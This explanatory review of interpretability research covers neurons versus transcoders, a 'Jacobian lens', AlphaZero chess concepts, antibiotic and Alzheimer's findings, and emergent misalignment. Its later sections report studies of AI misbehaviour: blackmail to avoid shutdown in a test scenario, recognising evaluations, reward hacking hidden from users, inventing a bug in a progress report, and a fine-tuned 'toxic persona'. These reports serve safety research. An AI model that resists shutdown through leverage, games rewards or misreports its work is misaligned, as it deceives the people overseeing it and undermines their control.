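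Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals. This lets outsiders check this kind of result, though not on the original Claude model.

### Neurons or learned features?

The transcoder is needed only if the model's own neurons are too hard to interpret directly. The usual reason for thinking so is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each one over several neurons.

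For example, two neurons can store three concepts as three directions at equal angles: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, a check for either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron responds to all three concepts, so researchers cannot tell from its activity alone which one is present. On this view, they have to separate the concepts before they can trace a circuit.

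In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. He had helped to find the circuit that first persuaded many researchers of the idea. In that circuit, an image model seemed to store a car concept in a combination of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination. A neuron in the same model responded to both cats and cars. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he argues that the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

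Cammarata also retrained this image model with a more modern architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of those in the retrained model's last layer were. He thinks most neurons that seem to do several jobs started with one job and expanded from there. For instance, a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

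His best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, since strongly positive and strongly negative values may mean different things. The 90% is a rough estimate, and he warns that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job, which both take a good deal of judgement. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

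Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied another Qwen model. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's main feed-forward layers to zero, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Using a description, a second model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and simulated its strong activations from the description. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

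Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reached similar results in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. They also used neurons alone to trace the steps from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. The two-step account of such questions therefore does not depend on transcoders.

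The reaction to Cammarata's essay was mixed. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because knowing what most neurons respond to is much less than knowing how they work together. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

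Ameisen and colleagues reported that a substitute model made of strongly active neurons did worse than one made of transcoder features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) got the same result at first. But after they trained one simple correction to the neurons' combined output, the neurons matched the original model's predictions better than the transcoders did. The transcoders were still better at reconstructing each layer's output, which suggests that some of what they capture has little effect on the model's behaviour.

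They also examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features were near-copies of single neurons. In the later layers of most of these models, the near-copies accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. When they trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of its features did not reappear. Of a million features in the largest dictionary, only about 22,000 reappeared, and roughly half of those were near-copies of neurons. A feature that depends on the random starting point may describe the transcoder more than the model.

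The same comparison also found evidence in favor of transcoders. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they were strongly active, but clearly harder over their full range. Transcoders were also much better at detecting particular two-word phrases. The chosen transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase in about 76% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. When a model translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active, while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented "red" more cleanly. Transcoder features that nearly copied neurons were also much rarer in the early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski are not sure that the original model uses the extra concepts found by transcoders, and they relied on automated measures of interpretability.

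Together, these results make strongly active neurons in later layers a good starting point, and a baseline that any learned dictionary should have to beat. Using these neurons requires no extra training, whereas a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute to train. It is still unclear whether separating concepts helps for early layers, weak activations and concepts that no single neuron represents.

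The choice of test texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the field was originally meant, in part, to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

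## Concepts a language model holds without writing them

An attribution graph covers one output on one prompt, and researchers must first train a dictionary of features and label them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which takes less work. For any activation, the lens lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Many of these words never appear in the output. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments below used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic.

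### The Jacobian lens

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at layer *n* while the model processes one token. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream, both at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. Each entry shows how fast one number in the final stream changes as one number at layer *n* changes. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 text samples, and over every pair of a token *t* and the same or a later token *t*′:

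*J*ₙ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*n*, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's own last step:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ₙ*h*))

Here norm rescales the numbers, *W*ᵤ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final stream into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The readout is the list of highest-scoring tokens.

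Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with what it is doing with the concept on that prompt. For example, a toy model might have a stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words. In the final stream, the first number is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "eight". At a middle layer, the first number represents "eight" and the second represents "spider", so the activation there, (0.5, 2), mostly represents "spider".

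On a prompt about a spider's legs, the Jacobian has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0.9). The 0.9 arises because the model uses "spider" to work out "eight" on this prompt. Multiplying by the activation gives 2 for "spider" and 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 for "eight", so the top word would be "eight". On another prompt, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, −0.9). When the two Jacobians are averaged, the 0.9 and −0.9 cancel, and the scores are 2 for "spider" and 0.5 for "eight". Without the rescaling, softmax turns these scores into 82% and 18%. The 82% measures how strongly the activation promotes "spider" in general, not the chance that "spider" will be the next word.

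An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and treats every layer as if its numbers were arranged like those of the final layer. In the toy model it would read (0.5, 2) as "eight". In real models it works fairly well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output from each layer, so it tends to give the final answer too early and miss the intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens found known intermediate concepts more reliably than both methods on all six of the paper's test sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It beat both with as few as 10 text samples.

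At each layer, the lens associates each word with a direction, called the word's J-lens vector. In the toy model, the vector for "spider" is (0, 1) and the vector for "eight" is (1, 0). A real model has more words than numbers in its stream, so some mixture of these vectors could reproduce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few vectors, usually no more than 25, can reproduce without negative amounts. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space. If the toy model allowed only one vector, the J-space component of (0.5, 2) would be (0, 2) and the remainder would be (0.5, 0).

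The J-space component is most of the activation in the toy model, but in Claude it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. The readouts were meaningful only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier ones were mostly noise, and later ones mostly showed the next token.

### Reports and instructions

The first experiments tested whether the model reports what is in its J-space. The researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was high in the readout. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the activations, without changing anything else, and the model answered "Rugby".

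This is partly because the lens is designed to find directions that affect the model's output. A harder test used concept representations found without the lens. For each concept, the team took the model's activation just before it replied to the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance of the result. Yet swapping that component put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%. When the team also held the relevant part of the J-space fixed, the 5% fell to zero.

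The model could also bring concepts into the J-space when told to. The researchers had it copy the same sentence about a painting under different instructions. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying, "orange" appeared in the readout. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven".

Some of this is priming, because mentioning a topic in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often. Telling the model not to think about a topic did not make it appear less often than mentioning it did. But the topic appeared much less often when the instruction called it irrelevant to the task, so the model does have some control. This control seems limited to the J-space. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the readout, while the output of a probe for Python that ignored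 the J-space hardly changed.

### Silent reasoning

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify the animal before it can answer "8". The word "spider" appeared in the readout at middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer to "6". On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one from the same category produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

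The "spider" vector might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check, the team compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer, and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers. They also repeated the experiment with representations found without the lens, for example exchanging China for France. Swapping only the J-space component changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder, which contained most of the variance, changed the answer as intended on 28%, but on only 6% when the J-space was held fixed.

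Arithmetic is an even better test. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout of Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the most likely answer, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead made 133 the most likely answer, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answer depended on which intermediate result 63 replaced, so the model must have carried out the remaining steps on it. Swapping the 4 or the 17, however, had almost no effect, which suggests that the model adds them outside the J-space.

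The lens also supports the earlier finding that Claude plans its rhymes. At the start of the second line of a couplet, the readout contained "fight", and the line ended in "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

If many parts of the model use the same representation, one swap should change the answers to many kinds of question. Replacing France with China made the model give Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. But swaps worked much less often for topics other than countries. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked and none of the 48 number swaps did. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere,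 or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

### What survives without the J-space

Much of what a language model does does not seem to depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout for all three tasks, so a word in the readout may play no part in the model's task.

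Whether information enters the J-space can depend on the task. A model that continues a text with lines of equal width has to track how many characters each line has. No numbers appeared in the readout while the model did this, but they did appear when the researchers asked for the number of characters. Swapping these numbers changed the model's answer from 46 to 65, while a similar swap did not affect where the model broke its lines.

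In a broader test, the team removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. With the heaviest ablation, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and it became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translation, summarising and writing sonnets. On mathematical word problems, ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues think writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them in the J-space. This would also explain why the lens is most useful for reasoning that the chain of thought leaves out.

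### Safety tests

In one well-known test, a model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But as it read the emails, before it wrote anything, the readout included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional".

The team then ablated the vectors for about 30 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Recognising the test therefore probably contributed to its good behaviour, though it still refused in most of the ablated runs, often on ethical grounds. The team compared these results with the intact model but did not test the effect of ablating 30 unrelated words, so general damage from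 the ablation may account for some of the change.

The lens can also reveal signs that a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. A score based on two words, "fictional" and "simulation", matched the results of activation verbalizers fairly well on where Opus 4.6 showed evaluation awareness.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. The first had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The team gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, made its reply begin with "I", and read the activation at that word. The readouts included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick", which almost never appeared in a normal model's readouts. The words were already common in the readouts after the model trained on documents describing ways to cheat, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating. Later safety training made them less common but did not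 remove them. The lens showed nothing unusual on requests unrelated to coding.

The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers during training, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts at the start of replies, even to "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a normal model's readouts. The logit lens showed neither word. For both models, however, the researchers already knew what the model had learned and counted words that matched it. Someone without that knowledge might have overlooked "reward" and "bias", which appeared among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat". Auditing teams had earlier studied the second model in a blind contest, which is a stricter kind of test.

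### Training the model on reflections it never writes

If silent reasoning uses representations of things the model might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it behaves when nobody interrupts it. The team tested this prediction with a technique called counterfactual reflection training:

1. They had Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks and stopped each one at a random point.
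2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection on the task.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection, without training it on the task itself.

Nobody asked the model to reflect in the two tests that followed. The first placed it in 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, then asked it for a progress report. On a scale from 0 (admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting it as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The second used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, such as by exaggerating a legal risk to increase fees. The deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

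Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the readouts. In the first test, ablating 176 of these words raised the trained model's score from 0.07 to 0.22, undoing most of the improvement, while the original model stayed at 0.25. In the second test, ablating 63 words raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of that effect was unrelated to the training. The first result is good evidence that the training worked by changing the contents of the J-space. Neither result shows whether this training works better than training a model on honest reports, because the comparison was with the original Haiku.

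### Reproduction, criticism and limits

The term "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of human consciousness, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has some of the functions of such a workspace, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also takes no position on this.

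Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They called the finding a landmark, but pointed out that feedback loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace, while a transformer passes information forward through its layers. They also questioned the J-space's apparent capacity of about 25 concepts, since people can usually hold only three or four items in mind. Further tests suggested that many of the 25 were related words for the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the readout at any time, and only one or two at any single layer.

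In a test they had proposed, the model read a sentence that implied France without naming it. After the researchers ablated "France" in the earlier part of the J-space's layers, the model could still name the country. But when they told it to name a different country, it wrongly said France about five times as often as before. The early representation seems to help the model avoid saying a word, so a word in the readout may be one the model is avoiding.

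Anthropic also invited comments from other researchers, which appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study possible consciousness in AI, accept that some representations have a special role but are less sure that these form a single system. The lens selects vectors with large effects on later output, and they could all have such effects without sharing any mechanism.

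Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reported in the same collection that he and his colleagues had reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He finds the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results overwhelming, but he is not convinced of every detail of its structure. Anthropic has released its code, and Neuronpedia offers the lens for open models, so others can repeat this part of the work. The blackmail and reflection results are harder to check because they depend on the internals of Claude models.

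Nanda expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses and to produce many false positives. Gurnee and colleagues describe limits that support this view. The lens can show only concepts that have a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". The team built an extension with about 12,700 common words that can show "blackmail" directly, but it sometimes gives the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does. A readout is also only a list, so one that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. The researchers cannot make sense of some readouts, and they do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

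The most serious limit for safety is that well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space, as the fluent Spanish did. Harmful behaviour might bypass it too if training had made it routine, so Gurnee and colleagues do not think the lens is enough for monitoring a model.

They also gave the lens to an AI agent that had to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented internally in six transcripts. The agent did about as well as one with an activation verbalizer on four transcripts and clearly worse on two. In one of those two, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. According to the verbalizer, the model had represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka", but the lens showed no Russian-related words that early. The benchmark's correct answers came from the earlier verbalizer study, so it can't determine whether the lens missed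 something or the verbalizer's description was wrong.

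## Chess and biology knowledge taken out of models

Most of the concepts researchers have found inside language models are familiar ones, such as Texas, spiders and rhyming words. A model that outperforms people at a task may also use concepts that people lack, and explaining the model could teach people something about the task. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and a long written tradition records what those players know.

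AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that it still developed many internal representations that correspond to human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players did not have, and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters.

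### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses these suggestions to explore many possible continuations, and AlphaZero picks the most favourable. Schut and colleagues compared the chosen line of play with worse lines from the same search. They reasoned that a concept behind the choice should be more strongly present in the network's activations along the chosen line.

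They represented each concept as a direction *v* in the activations of one layer, and found it by solving this problem:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every move *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation after move *t* of the chosen line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the activation at the same point in a worse line. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in *v*, ignoring minus signs, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero.

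Suppose a layer has only three numbers. After one move, the activation is (2, 1, 3) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) on the worse line. After two moves, the activations are (3, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3). Suppose also that the chosen line must score at least 1 point more each time. Without a minimum gap, a direction of all zeros would satisfy the formula. The smallest direction that works is (1, 0, 0), which gives scores of 2 against 1 and then 3 against 1. The second number also differs after two moves, but it has a weight of zero because the first number is enough.

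To narrow down the possible directions, Schut and colleagues used several worse lines for each position, branching off at different moves. When AlphaZero seemed to be preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They took their positions from games where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was 75 Elo points stronger, enough to expect about 61% of the points in a match, so these positions probably involved things AlphaZero had learned late.

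### Screening for teachability and novelty

This procedure produces many directions that are useless or already familiar, so the team screened them twice. The first screen tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, the team collected "prototypes", positions where AlphaZero's chosen line satisfies the same inequalities. As the student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's preferred move on less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others.

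The team also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any lesson from a much stronger player might help. Students trained on prototypes improved more, even when tested on random positions. This screen removed 97.6% of the directions.

The second screen measured novelty. The team ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and extracted a set of basic directions from each group's activations. They then tried to rebuild every concept from a fixed number of these directions:

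novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If the errors were 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the novelty score would be 0.2. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 original directions, about 24 would pass the first screen and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A positive score is only indirect evidence that an idea is new to people, because grandmasters may know ideas that rarely appear in their games. Schut and colleagues accept that players already knew many elements of these concepts, and say the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines them. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a related pattern in another strong chess model, where early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy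 but deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. The deeper layers might contain knowledge that people lack, or they might just convert the model's knowledge into a choice of move.

### Four grandmasters

The four players had all held world championship titles. They first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

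In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakens the king's position so much that White can later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's sequences of moves, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

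All four players improved:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper prints +6 for the fourth player, which does not match the counts.) Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Almost half of the gain came from the first player, whose score started at zero and so could not fall.

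Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. A standard error estimates how far chance might have shifted an average. The reported one is too small, because the published counts imply at least 0.3. The gain may still be real, but it is much less certain than the paper suggests. If studying the solutions had no effect and scores were as likely to fall as to rise, the ten scores that changed would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time.

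The lack of a control group is a larger problem. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, counterintuitive moves, and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they think players at this level already look for such moves routinely. A second group of grandmasters could have served as a control by studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, the comparison the team made with its student networks. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess-teaching experiment with controls, in which one group of learners gets no explanations and another gets placebo explanations.

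It is also unclear how much the explainability method contributed, because people can learn from a program's moves alone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human Go players improved because of superhuman programs' creative moves. The grandmasters also saw only moves. Researchers used the concept directions to choose the puzzles, which helped the student networks, but nobody tested whether choosing puzzles this way helped the grandmasters.

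Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that drawing statistical conclusions would require a larger study. They published the puzzles, so others can try them on new players, but AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to check how the team found the concepts.

### A class of antibiotics

In biology, researchers can test what they learn from a model in the laboratory. Wong and Collins's team tested 39,312 compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that can cause abscesses and sepsis, and on three types of human cell (*‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*, 2023). They used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. The networks predicted how well 12,076,365 other compounds would stop the bacterium and how toxic they would be to human cells. The team kept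 3,646 compounds with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, a new structure and suitable chemical properties.

After predicting the compounds' activity, the team looked for each one's "rationale", a part of the molecule that accounts for much of its predicted activity. Software repeatedly removes atoms and bonds and scores what is left. For example, if a molecule scores 0.9, still scores 0.85 without a side chain, but drops to 0.1 without part of a ring, the search would keep the ring and discard the side chain.

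The team calculated rationales for 380 of the compounds and tested those compounds in the laboratory. They then focused on one rationale that two promising compounds shared. Both compounds worked against drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists common antibiotics. One also reduced MRSA in two kinds of infection in mice. The compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. The team could not have learned this from the rationale, because the networks had no information about how a drug works.

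Both compounds would have made the list without the rationales, since the team filtered by predicted activity before it calculated any. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* recounts that an earlier network, trained on 2,335 compounds, led researchers to the antibiotic halicin without this step. The rationales linked the two compounds and pointed to a structural class, which gives chemists a starting point for designing related drugs. They also helped the team decide which compounds to study in detail.

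It is harder to say whether rationales also lead to more successful drugs. Wong and Collins report that their approach substantially raised the rate of true discoveries, but the approach includes predictions and filters as well as rationales. Lynn Silver, an outside consultant they quote, thought the system might well improve the odds "compared with random screening". A stricter comparison would be with the same number of high-scoring compounds, chosen and tested without looking at their rationales.

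The experiments confirmed that the compounds work against bacteria in the laboratory, and that one of them also works in mice. The compounds are still far from being medicines. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026) report in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery* that about 90% of candidate molecules in traditional drug development fail in preclinical work or in phase I, the first trials in people.

### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

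Wong's team explained predictions by changing the input, while Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, analyzes a model's activations. The company Prima Mente trained the model, Pleiades, on human DNA and on methylation, the small chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente then built a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The classifier's training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis.

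Goodfire expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation, which earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. Probes showed that the activations contained information about both methylation and fragment length. To find out which the classifier used, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

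The researchers then tested whether fragment length could predict the disease without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They ran a selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 candidates that were selected at least 90 times. A simple formula based on these 11 scored 0.78 in a separate group of 25 people, on the same ranking measure as the X-ray models, where guessing scores 0.5. A formula based on methylation scored 0.55, and one based on the fragments' cell types scored 0.54. A formula that combined all three kinds of data scored 0.84.

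With only 25 people, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. Fragment length probably predicts the disease better than guessing, but the intervals overlap too much to establish that it predicts better than methylation.

Without an explanation, Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, would have given a diagnosis but no indication of what to study next. People could also have misunderstood what the model relied on. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that Pleiades identified DNA from brain and immune cells as predictors of Alzheimer's, but cell type alone did little better than chance in Goodfire's test. The explanation pointed to the length of DNA fragments instead. Cancer researchers were already studying fragment length, so someone might have tried it for Alzheimer's anyway, and testing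 it did not require Pleiades. Goodfire calls the benefit of the explanation "hypothesis triage", or choosing what to test first from a very large number of possibilities.

The finding could still be a shortcut like those the X-ray models relied on, because the way a laboratory handles blood can affect the DNA in it. This is less likely because the patients and the comparison group came from the same study and were similar in age and sex, and the formula still worked on people from another study. Goodfire says that fragment length may reflect a confounder, and that finding a biological cause would take experiments. The formula also scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but it could also mean that the formula does not transfer well to new data.

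The result has not yet been independently confirmed. Goodfire wrote in January that validation in larger groups was under way. On its web page *Life Sciences*, the company already calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, which is premature for a signal tested on 25 people. The same page describes newer work on ClinVar, a public database of gene variants and their links to disease. Goodfire claims the best predictions so far of which variants are harmful, based on 839,000 variants, and offers interpretable predictions for all 4.2 million. Agreement with the database's existing classifications would be useful evidence of accuracy. To count as a new discovery, a prediction would have to concern a variant whose effects nobody yet knows, and laboratory work would have to confirm it.

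## Why narrow bad training spreads, and how internal directions help

Developers often want to know why training has changed a model in a way they did not intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a puzzling case when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained none of this. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

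### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

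To find out what had changed inside the model, the team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while making no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment, so the features had a causal effect in both directions.

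The most powerful feature, which the team named "toxic persona", was strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It was also active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that told the model to play a character. Adding the feature made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain and recommend illegal acts, but did not make it less accurate about facts, as adding a sarcasm feature did.

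This suggests an explanation for the puzzle. A model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious character because that character makes insecure code more likely, and the character's other habits come with it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets only a score for each answer, also produced emergent misalignment. The chain of thought of one model trained this way mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

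The feature also gave an early warning. When only 5% of the training data was bad, its activity had already risen substantially, but the misalignment test still showed 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. However, the researchers had chosen the feature because they knew it affected this misbehaviour. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to read the list and recognise the problem.

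In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) replicated the main result in four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

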